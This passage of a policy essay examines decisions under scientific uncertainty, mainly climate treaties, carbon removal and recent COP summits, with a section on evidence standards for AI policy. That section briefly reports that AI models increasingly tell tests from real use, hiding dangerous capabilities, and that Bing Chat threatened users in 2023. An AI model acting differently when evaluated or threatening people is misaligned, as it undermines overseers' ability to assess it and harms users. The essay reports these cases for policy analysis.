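William Nordhaus, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), replied that the result holds only under special conditions, and that its assumption about welfare implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of ruin from any source. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), added that if the harm from a catastrophe is limited, a thin tail can justify as much spending as a fat one. Shulman and Thornley set such a limit by valuing each American life at $7 million. Weitzman himself did not think anyone should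 spend without limit. Even if these criticisms are right, a cost-benefit analysis can still depend heavily on what it assumes about the worst cases.

### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

These arguments still rely on probabilities. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Gardiner asks what people should do when they have no probabilities worth trusting. He takes over a rule that the philosopher John Rawls discussed, called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, the rule would be absurd, since it would stop people from crossing the road to collect a prize. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions:

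- The decision-makers have no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they find unacceptable.
- The threats they are considering are realistic.

Suppose nobody could estimate the chance of 0.3 in the earlier example. Acting now would cost at most 10, while waiting could cost 44. If the government could easily afford 10 but 44 would ruin it, the principle would favor acting. But if spending 10 would also ruin it, the cautious option would be unacceptable too, and the principle would not clearly favor either option.

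These restrictions answer the common complaint that precaution forbids everything, including precaution itself, but they leave a lot to argue about. A country that needs cheap energy to escape poverty may care a great deal about the gains it would give up. And it is hard to call a threat realistic without a rough idea of its probability, which people lack under the first condition.

### Thresholds and cooperation

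Uncertainty can also stop a group from acting even when all its members want to. In an experiment reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

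When players knew they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups succeeded. All ten succeeded when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, so uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make groups less likely to succeed. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, no group bought enough to be safe, and nearly all bought too few to reduce the risk at all.

The reason is that a chip is worth less to its buyer when the threshold is more uncertain. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *w* chips, each chip bought within that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1/*w*, so it is worth €15/*w* + €0.05 to the buyer. With a range of 100, that is €0.20, so a selfish player won't pay €1 for an expensive chip, although it is worth €2 to the whole group. An expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only when the range is narrower than about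 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with different ranges:

| Chips needed | Worth of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the 150th | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
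| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed on the side of the line where the calculation predicts it would. The results in the top and bottom rows exactly match those from 2012, so the two papers probably share these groups and are not fully independent evidence.

Real negotiators may get better information partway through. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested the effect of this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), using a ten-round game in which groups of six were first told that the threshold was anywhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $108 and $132. They gave significantly more in the remaining rounds than groups that got no warning. Seventy percent of them reached $120,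 compared with 30 percent of the groups without a warning, but with ten groups in each condition, chance could explain this difference (P = 0.18). A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, had little effect.

So better science might help governments cooperate, but only if it locates the dangerous threshold very precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that climate science can do this, and warn that signals of an approaching tipping point may come too late to use. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, a theoretical analysis, Barrett (2012) finds that uncertainty about the threshold typically makes coordination collapse, and that it matters little whether the probability distribution has fat or thin tails.

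The 2012 experiment also produced a result that looks much like a shadow solution. With the threshold between 100 and 200, groups proposed an average of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. More than a third of the players bought only the ten chips they could get cheaply. Yet nobody was passing costs to a later generation, and no celebration reassured anyone. A large gap between a target and what people do can come from ordinary free-riding, so on its own it is weak evidence of moral corruption.

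### Doubt as a tactic

The players faced real uncertainty, but companies have exaggerated scientific uncertainty. The tobacco industry is the best-documented case because lawsuits forced it to release millions of pages of internal papers. In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954, cigarette makers published a statement in more than 400 newspapers saying there was no proof of this link, and promised to pay for research. Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product."

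Tobacco companies paid for research for more than forty years, but much of the money went to general biology and other possible causes of disease, so it was unlikely to settle whether smoking killed people. By 1964, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Yet a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to do nothing without reasonably positive evidence. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

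ExxonMobil also had good forecasts. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists did. In public, the company stressed uncertainty and disparaged climate models.

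ExxonMobil denies that it misled people and says its understanding developed along with that of other scientists. A forecast can turn out to be right even if its author was unsure of it at the time. The contrast between the company's private and public statements is better evidence that it misled people than the accuracy of its forecasts, because it publicly dismissed the kind of model its own scientists were using.

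### The dispute over evidence for AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

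The dilemma is harder for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity risks, but for risks that depend on future capabilities, they have to rely more on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Waiting may not produce the missing evidence. They report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

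Several people have argued for waiting. In 2024, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and colleagues objected to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules based on empirical evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a more qualified position, asking for a high standard of evidence only where policymakers would be making major commitments.

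*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is indispensable but argues that setting too high a standard for evidence makes it harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023. Lawyers advise firms not to write down dangers that could be used against them in court, which encourages something close to willful ignorance. Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded.

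Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they do it. They think limited knowledge can be a fair reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but that it is a reason to require registration of large models, incident reporting and whistle-blower protection, because these produce evidence.

The earlier example shows why this argument is strong. Suppose there is only a 0.2 chance that the question will be settled if developers don't have to report anything. Waiting then has an expected cost of about 12, compared with 10 for acting now. If reporting rules costing 1 raised that chance to 0.7, the expected cost of waiting would fall to about 8.1, including the cost of the rules. People who want to wait for evidence therefore have a particular reason to support such rules.

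The argument for waiting is that early rules can be badly aimed and expensive. Some proposals cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training and from extra computing power during use, so a threshold based on initial training could miss some of the models that matter. Casper and colleagues agree that such thresholds are poor measures of risk, but think that using them for registration would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork.

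That may be too optimistic. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that after the EU's data protection law took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. The law went well beyond reporting, and people may have been better off without some of the lost apps. But the study shows that a rule can keep products from ever being released. Reporting rules could also become a shadow solution if developers filed documents that no agency had the staff to read.

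Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess whether quotations come from the AI debate or from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations do sound alike, but that is little evidence of whether the speakers are right. In 1965, Congress had strong evidence that cigarettes were killing people, whereas nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence of mass casualties from AI. Casper and colleagues also object that Bommasani's article did not disclose the business interests of five of its seventeen authors, which is a good reason to check its argument carefully.

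### Telling a reason from an excuse

One test is whether people who want to wait will say what evidence would change their minds. In the example where irreversible harm is set at 30, acting now is better once the chance of real danger exceeds about 23 percent, compared with 71 percent without that harm. Two people could honestly disagree about how much harm acting or waiting could do, and so need different amounts of evidence, but each should be able to say roughly how much they need. Casper and colleagues complain that the milestones in Bommasani's article, such as a taxonomy of risks, are so vague that existing work may already meet them.

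It also helps to see whether people who want to wait support the search for the evidence they are waiting for. The tobacco companies show that funding research is not enough, because the research has to be able to produce results its funders don't want. Newsom did better by this test. After his veto, he asked a group of experts to advise on AI policy, and in September 2025 he acted on some of their advice by signing SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law is weaker than the bill he vetoed, which would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

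The third test is whether people who want to wait demand as much evidence for good news as for bad. Someone who dismisses a laboratory study of dangerous behaviour because laboratories are unlike the real world should be equally unimpressed when a model passes a laboratory safety test. Likewise, people who want action can't treat every failed test as proof of danger while dismissing every passed test as meaningless.

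Decisions can require different amounts of proof even when they get equal scrutiny. It is reasonable to ask for much more evidence before banning a technology than before asking its makers to report accidents, since a mistaken ban would do more harm. A standard that rises each time the evidence gets close to meeting it would look like an excuse, and this is easier to notice if people have stated their standard publicly beforehand.

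## Were the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement genuine climate solutions?

Governments have adopted two major treaties to carry out the promise they made at Rio in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits for industrialised countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets every country set its own. Neither has come close to preventing dangerous warming, but a treaty can fall far short of its goal and still prevent some emissions. To judge whether either treaty was a shadow solution, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

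### How Kyoto worked

Kyoto gave 38 countries a limit on their average emissions in 2008–2012, measured against 1990. The fifteen countries then in the European Union accepted a joint cut of 8 percent, the United States 7 percent, and Japan and Canada 6 percent each. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level, and Australia could go 8 percent above it. Together the limits amounted to a cut of about 5 percent. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits.

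Each country received allowances equal to its limit and could trade them. A country that emitted 106 against a limit of 100 could comply by buying 6 allowances from a seller with some to spare, or by paying for projects that cut emissions abroad. This makes sense if the seller has cut emissions more cheaply than the buyer could.

Some countries that sold emission allowances under Kyoto had cut nothing for the sake of the climate. Industry in the former communist countries collapsed after 1990, so a country there might hold 100 allowances and need only 60. A country that was 6 allowances short could comply by buying 6 of the 40 spare ones, although neither country had made any effort to cut emissions. Critics called these surplus allowances "hot air".

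Kyoto did have a penalty for countries that exceeded their emissions limits. Under rules that governments agreed at Marrakesh in 2001, a country would lose 1.3 allowances in the next period for each one it was short, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. But governments had yet to negotiate the next period's limits, so a country expecting to lose allowances could hold out for a limit that was looser by the same amount. Governments eventually agreed on a second period, from 2013 to 2020, but ratified it so slowly that it came into force on 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

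A country could also avoid the penalty by leaving the protocol, as Canada did. By 2011, Canada's emissions were roughly a fifth above their 1990 level, and its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that buying enough allowances to comply would cost about C$14 billion. Canada gave a year's notice and left in December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended.

### Gardiner's charge against Kyoto

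The United States had signed the Kyoto Protocol but refused to ratify it. The other governments finished most of the rules without the United States at Bonn in July 2001, and the EU's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said they could now "look our children in the eye and be proud of what we have done". Gardiner (2004), in *The Global Warming Tragedy and the Dangerous Illusion of the Kyoto Protocol*, thought they should be wary of doing so, and that none of them should relish facing their grandchildren.

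He argued that Kyoto was much too weak, while its best-known critics complained that it demanded too much. At best, it seemed a prudent way for the present generation to wait and see. He cited a UN forecast that developed countries' emissions would rise by 8 percent between 2000 and 2010. He also mentioned a claim that Canada's prime minister had ratified the treaty mainly to leave a difficult problem for a rival who would succeed him. If true, this would be buck-passing over a very short period.

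Supporters replied that Kyoto was a first step. *The Kyoto Placebo*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says they consoled themselves that the treaty had at least put the building blocks of a workable plan in place. Gardiner asked why governments were then not hurrying to take the second step. The question is fair, but the delay does not prove bad faith, because governments that wanted to move faster still had to persuade their voters and the countries without emissions limits.

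The version of Kyoto that governments adopted in 1997 was also more demanding than the one they celebrated in 2001. *The Lessons of Kyoto*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, estimates that the United States would have had to emit about 30 percent less carbon dioxide in 2010 than it otherwise would have. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that lacked meaningful participation by developing countries. After the United States withdrew, the remaining countries no longer had to compete with it for Russia's surplus emission allowances, and they also agreed to generous credits for forests. In a paper that Gardiner cites, the economist Christoph Böhringer asks whether these changes reduced the protocol's effect from little to nothing.

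This history fits Gardiner's account of a weak accord that its makers applaud, but it also fits an ordinary failed negotiation in which the largest polluter left and the others had to weaken the rules to keep Japan and Russia in.

### Compliance and depth

*Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that the fact that countries usually keep treaties, which defenders of treaties often point out, may only show that the treaties asked for little. The paper defines the depth of an agreement as how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. A country complies if it does what the agreement requires, even if that requires no change. A deep agreement gives countries more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement, and countries that don't want enforcement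 will tend to sign shallow agreements and keep them.

Judging climate treaties by compliance can favor a treaty that has no effect over one that reduces emissions. Suppose a country emits 100 units and would drop to 95 anyway because it is closing old coal mines. It would comply with a treaty limit of 96 without doing anything differently. If a limit of 80 instead led it to cut emissions to 85, it would breach the treaty, but the treaty would have prevented 10 units of emissions.

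*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016), by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen, examines the final figures and finds that all 36 countries that took part fully met their commitments. This group excludes the United States and Canada. Only nine of the 36, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted more than their limits, and all nine made up the difference with allowances or credits. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined limit.

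Most of this achievement was hot air, which Shishlov and colleagues put at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Rules for counting forests and other land contributed another 0.4 billion. Together, the two come to 2.6 billion tonnes, slightly more than the margin by which the group complied. Shishlov and colleagues also estimate that the group would still have complied if the United States and Canada had taken part.

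Some of the credits that countries bought encouraged production of the gases they were meant to cut. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia*, found that chemical plants produced far more of certain waste gases once they could earn credits for destroying them.

Kyoto may still have had an effect, since the western European countries and Japan had no industrial collapse to lower their emissions. To measure that effect, economists have to estimate what countries with limits would have emitted without them. *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success* (Nada Maamoun, 2019) finds that emissions were about 7 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler, 2017) finds very little evidence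 that Kyoto reduced emissions in the major emitting countries with limits.

Both papers use economies without Kyoto emission limits to estimate what emissions would have been without the protocol. Almer and Winkler compare each major emitter with a weighted mix of these economies whose earlier emissions moved like that country's. Maamoun uses the economies without limits to estimate how shared influences, such as oil prices and recessions, affect emissions over time. She then predicts what the countries with limits would have emitted without them and averages the differences between those predictions and actual emissions.

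The choice of comparison group matters because nearly every rich country had an emissions limit, which leaves no good match for Germany or Japan. Suppose a country's emissions fell from 100 to 95. If emissions in its comparison group rose from 100 to 102, Kyoto appears to have cut emissions by about 7 percent. If they fell to 96 in another reasonable group, the apparent cut is only about 1 percent. A comparison will overstate Kyoto's effect if it relies heavily on fast-growing economies or doesn't account for the 2008 financial crisis, which hit many of the countries with limits especially hard.

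Averaging also makes a modest effect easier to detect. A gap of 5 percent in one country could be chance if the same method often produces gaps that large in countries that had no limit. An average gap of 5 percent across dozens of countries is much harder to attribute to chance, but it may come mostly from small emitters that matter little to the climate. The two results are therefore partly compatible, because finding little evidence in single countries does not rule out an average effect of a few percent.

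Even 7 percent may overstate Kyoto's benefit to the climate. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, 2012) found a similar fall in countries' domestic emissions, but no fall in the emissions from what they consumed, because emissions from imported goods offset the domestic cuts. And if the countries with limits produced about a quarter of the world's emissions, cutting theirs by 7 percent would lower the world total by less than 2 percent. Kyoto probably achieved something, but an effect this small is not enough to call it a solution.

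### What the Paris Agreement makes binding

Kyoto's failure to hold the United States and Canada persuaded many governments that they would get wider participation by asking for less. The Paris Agreement is a binding treaty, but most of what it binds countries to do is procedural:

| Article | What countries must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2: temperature | Nothing specific to any country; it sets the shared goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C | Who does how much |
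| 4: pledges | Submit a new pledge every five years and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it | How large the pledge is, and whether the country achieves it |
| 13: reporting | Report emissions and progress, and take part in expert review | Whether the pledge is adequate, which the reviewers may not judge |
| 14: global stocktake | Assess collective progress every five years, starting in 2023 | How each country responds |
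| 15: compliance | Work with a committee of experts | Any punishment, since the committee must be "non-punitive" |

Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, each new pledge "will" go further than the last, and rich countries "should" take the lead. Both words are weaker than "shall", which the treaty uses for reporting. The final draft said that rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, and the American delegation refused to accept the draft until the French presidency changed the word to "should".

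Countries don't reliably meet even their procedural duties. They had to submit new pledges in early 2025, but by September only 60 countries, which produce 63 percent of world emissions, had submitted or announced one, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025).

The International Court of Justice has since read the Paris Agreement more strictly. Its advisory opinion of July 2025 said that countries' pledges must be capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal, and that countries must make serious efforts to fulfil them. The opinion is not itself binding, but people who sue their governments can cite it.

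The Paris Agreement also cannot stop countries from leaving. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again in January 2026 after President Trump gave a year's notice. That month, his administration also said it would leave the 1992 convention. The United States faced no penalty under Paris like the one Canada avoided by leaving Kyoto.

### Catalyst or dangerous incrementalism?

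The political scientist Thomas Hale defends this design in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020). He argues that climate change differs from a standard Prisoner's Dilemma in ways that make voluntary pledges more promising. Countries often benefit from cutting their own emissions, for example through cleaner air. They also differ in how much they want to act, and action gets easier as more of them act. The main difficulty is then getting the first countries to start, and penalties matter less.

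In a simple example, five countries value a clean power system at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, counting only benefits to themselves. The system costs 9, so only the first country buys it. But if each purchase lowers the price by 2 for everyone else, the second country can buy at 7, the third at 5, the fourth at 3 and the fifth at 1. All five end up with clean power without any threats. If each purchase lowered the price by only 0.5, the second country would face a price of 8.5, and no other country would buy.

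Hale's view, like Moellendorf's point about cheap renewables, is a serious reply to Gardiner because it does not require anyone to care about the future. The growth of solar power supports it. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) describes a 2026 assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which found that solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP expected in the year of the Paris conference. But the world still uses more coal, oil and gas every year, although the growth has slowed. Cheap panels give people a reason to build solar farms, but not necessarily to close coal plants they have already paid for.

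Robert Keohane and Michael Oppenheimer are more cautious in *Paris: Beyond the Climate Dead End through Pledge and Review?* (2016). They say that negotiators succeeded in Paris by accepting vague obligations, and that many governments will be tempted to use the vagueness to do less. The agreement's success will depend on whether domestic supporters of climate action can use it as leverage. For example, an opposition party can embarrass a minister over a missed pledge, but only if the party's voters care that it was missed.

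In *Dangerous Incrementalism of the Paris Agreement* (2019), Jen Iris Allan argues that the agreement may do harm because it largely repackages rules that had already proved inadequate, and governments and campaigners give those rules unearned legitimacy by celebrating it as a solution. This is close to Gardiner's account of a shadow solution, although her argument does not depend on his claim about generations. It would be strongest if praise for Paris had displaced something better. But after Copenhagen in 2009, it is hard to name a stronger treaty that the large emitters would have joined in 2015.

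Hale and Allan disagree partly about how review affects later pledges. In Barrett and Dannenberg's pledge-and-review experiment, the review process raised pledges more than contributions. Real governments have made several rounds of pledges since 2015, so their record is better evidence than the experiment.

### How much did Paris change?

Projections of future warming have fallen since 2015. NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* reports that existing policies pointed to about 3.6°C by 2100 when governments met in Paris, and to about 2.6°C ten years later. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives a fall from 3–3.5°C at the time of Paris. Its recent figures, together with those for 2026, are less encouraging:

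| UNEP report | Warming by 2100 on current policies | If countries also fulfil their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Much of this movement does not reflect effort. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025 to changes in method and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C, so the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". According to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the 2026 report, attributed that year's worse outlook to the withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions.

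A single year's change in emissions is weak evidence of a trend because the estimates can be revised by more than the change itself. In 2025, UNEP put 2024 emissions at 57.7 billion tonnes, but its 2026 figures imply about 58.5 billion for that year. Emissions in 2025 were an estimated 58.4 billion tonnes. The apparent fall of 0.1 billion tonnes is much smaller than the revision, and UNEP does not claim that emissions have peaked.

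To follow the path with the lowest overshoot that UNEP considers, the world would have to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035, but countries' pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 percent, the Mail & Guardian reports. Its account also shows that an indicator can improve while conduct gets worse. The gap between what countries pledge and what their policies would achieve appears to have narrowed in 2026, mostly because the United States dropped its pledge and UNEP no longer counts it.

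Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument also applies to the pledges. UNEP expects only six G20 members to meet their unconditional targets for 2030: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. India can meet its target while its total emissions rise, because the target is relative to the size of its economy. Türkiye's emissions grew more in 2025 than those of any country except the United States, according to NDTV. The EU cut its emissions that year but is not among the six, because it set a much harder target.

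Some of the fall in projected warming would probably have happened without Paris, because solar panels were already getting cheaper before 2015, thanks largely to German subsidies and Chinese factories. NewClimate Institute believes that Paris drove national reforms that would probably not have happened otherwise. This is plausible, since many governments adopted net-zero targets after 2015, and the agreement gave them a reason and a timetable. But nobody can test the claim as economists tested Kyoto, because almost every country joined Paris, leaving no group to compare them with.

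There is good evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. In the more than 220 evaluations that UNEP's 2026 report draws on, measures aimed at electricity cut that sector's emissions by 9 percent on average, while carbon taxes and trading schemes cut emissions by 5 to 13 percent. If a government passed such a law because of Paris, the resulting cuts can be credited to the agreement, but the evaluations don't measure how many governments did so.

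Paris probably accounts for some of the fall of up to 1°C, perhaps a few tenths of a degree. Even that would matter a great deal to people in 2100, and it would be hard to call an agreement that achieved it empty. But a path to 2.6°C under a treaty that promises well below 2°C still fits Gardiner's newer definition of a shadow solution, because the effort is small compared with the danger.

### Carbon removal and the bill for later

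UNEP now says the world will exceed 1.5°C of warming. In its best scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Ending this period above the limit, called "overshoot", would require net-negative emissions, which means removing more carbon dioxide from the air than people emit. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) places this net removal in the second half of the century, when most of the officials now setting targets will have retired or died.

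The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates in its *AR6 SYR Longer Report* (2023) that reversing 0.1°C of warming would take about 220 billion tonnes of net carbon dioxide removal, with a likely range of 160 to 370 billion. At 10 billion tonnes a year, that would take 22 years, with a range of 16 to 37. Current removal is about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it from planting and restoring forests, according to Resilience's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* (2026). At that rate, reversing 0.1°C would take about a century.

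UNEP estimates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's level, about 200 billion tonnes, raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. So people who use the energy for five years can leave a later group with 22 years of removal, even if that group removes carbon dioxide more than four times as fast as people do now.

| | The people who emit | The people who remove |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | About 5 years | About 22 years at 10 billion tonnes a year |
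| What they get | Five years of energy | 0.1°C less warming than they inherited |
| What they pay | The ordinary price of fuel | $22–66 trillion at $100–300 a tonne |

The bottom row uses the IPCC's range for machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air. Cheaper methods exist, but they can remove only a limited amount of carbon dioxide. SRM360 reports a UNEP finding that even if fossil fuel emissions and deforestation stopped today, a hundred years of dedicated forestry would lower temperatures by only a tenth of a degree.

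UNEP estimates that people will have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO₂ to bring warming all the way back to 1.5°C. This is less than a rate of 220 billion tonnes per tenth of a degree would suggest, probably in part because lower methane emissions would also cool the planet. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Safe scale-up of CO₂ removal is needed to tackle hard-to-abate emissions* warns that if warming releases more carbon from soils and forests than scientists expect, people may need to remove hundreds of billions of tonnes on top of current estimates.

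Governments have not planned for removal on this scale. National plans add up to 3.6 billion tonnes of removal a year in 2050, compared with 8.8 billion in the most ambitious scenarios, according to State of CDR's *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*. Future generations also can't count on having room to store it all. Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* cites UNEP's warning that just holding carbon dioxide emissions at net zero could fill the estimated storage space in sedimentary rock by 2200.

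Discounting helps explain why the plans looked acceptable, since it makes removal decades from now look cheap today. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues (2019) found in *The Role of the Discount Rate for Emission Pathways and Negative Emissions* that lowering the discount rate in their model from 5 to 2 percent more than halved the overshoot of the carbon budget. It also reduced net-negative emissions over the century by about 300 billion tonnes, removal that the higher rate had left to future generations.

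Even if later generations bring temperatures back down, they can't undo all the damage. In SWP's *Overshoot* (2025), Oliver Geden and Andy Reisinger point out that heatwaves should become less frequent as temperatures fall, but extinct species will not return and poverty caused by disasters may last well beyond the temperature peak. They also describe a political problem for later governments, since a carbon tax raises money while people emit, but paying for carbon removal is a large expense. They found that Denmark was the only EU country with a national net-negative target, a 110 percent cut in emissions by 2050.

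Overshoot lets a government keep citing the 1.5°C target in speeches after missing it. Ministers now in office will have left before a target due in 2100 can be missed. This resembles the creative myopia that Gardiner criticised in the case for geoengineering research, except that it relies on carbon removal instead of sulphates.

But carbon removal is not a shadow solution. People can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming, so even an honest government would want a great deal of removal. IIASA stresses in *UN report urges immediate action on overshoot* that UNEP's researchers recommend removal in addition to rapid cuts, not as a replacement for them. Climate Analytics complains in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that the UNEP report hardly mentions phasing out fossil fuels. Countries shift the burden when they keep emitting and count on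 removal that nobody has agreed to fund.

### From Dubai to Antalya

Since 2015, governments have met at conferences of the parties, or COPs, to decide how to carry out the Paris Agreement. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, they finished the first global stocktake and for the first time called on countries to move away from fossil fuels, but they set no dates for individual countries. COP29 in Baku, a year later, dealt mainly with money, and rich countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035.

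At COP30 in Belém in 2025, more than 80 countries wanted a stronger commitment on fossil fuels, but some oil producers opposed it. *Final deal at Cop30 stops short of commitment* (Bardsley, 2025) reports that the final text only told countries to take the Dubai decision "into account". The Brazilian presidency promised a separate road map for leaving fossil fuels, which fewer than half of the countries supported. Governments also called for tripling adaptation funding by 2035, five years later than in earlier drafts. *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* (Dinakar, 2025) says the conference postponed its purpose until the next summit, in Antalya, Türkiye.

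COP31 ended there on Sunday 22 November 2026 without an overarching decision. The Turkish and Australian organisers had proposed an "Antalya Pact" that acknowledged the coming overshoot and promoted carbon capture but did not mention fossil fuels. The EU, represented by Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, rejected it, as did the Marshall Islands, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize and others. The conference decides by consensus, so their refusal blocked the pact. According to Hindustan Times' *No deal*, this was the first time since Copenhagen that governments had not formally adopted a summit's main political text.

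This looks like the refusal of a shadow solution. Outlook India's *EU Rejects Antalya Pact As COP31 Becomes Longest-Ever UN Climate Summit* quotes O'Brien as saying that the EU would not accept an outcome that "greenwashes fossil fuel". Panama's negotiator, Ana Aguilar, objected that the text repeated old commitments without closing the gap between what countries do and what the science shows is necessary. If a weak accord does harm by reassuring people, the delegates did something useful by blocking one that governments could have celebrated.

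The island states' refusal is the most convincing, since they have the most to lose from warming and gain little from oil. The EU's motives are less clear. Poorer countries wanted more money for adaptation, and European governments said they did not intend to go beyond their existing pledges, according to Fakti's *COP31 Ends Without Agreement Due to Dispute Over Fossil Fuels*. Hindustan Times reports that India told the conference developing countries had been told not to expect rich ones to engage on climate finance at all. One interpretation is that the EU chose to fight over a phrase because that cost less than providing more finance.

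The record offers some support for the charge. A year earlier in Belém, the EU had accepted a text that referred to the Dubai decision without demanding a phase-out, and the last draft in Antalya also referred to that decision indirectly. The phrase the EU wanted would not have been binding, and fossil fuel use had kept rising after governments agreed to it in 2023. But the EU had set its position on fossil fuels before the conference, so it did not invent the demand at the last moment to avoid paying. Norway and Britain also criticised the text. A government can sincerely want stronger language on oil and also be unwilling to pay poorer countries to do without it.

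Gardiner's comparison with the battle of the sexes fits part of the dispute. One side would have preferred a text that named fossil fuels and promised little money. Saudi Arabia and its allies preferred one that endorsed carbon capture and let every country choose its own solutions. Either text could have left later generations with much the same emissions. Russia argued that cutting the supply of fuel faster than demand would cause shortages and deepen poverty. This argument is worth considering, although Russia is also a large exporter of oil and gas.

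Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya also tried to delay the IPCC's next major reports, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. This is weak evidence of willful ignorance. Governments may want to avoid unwelcome findings before the next round of pledges, but developing countries have also long complained that a rushed schedule makes it hard for their own scientists to take part.

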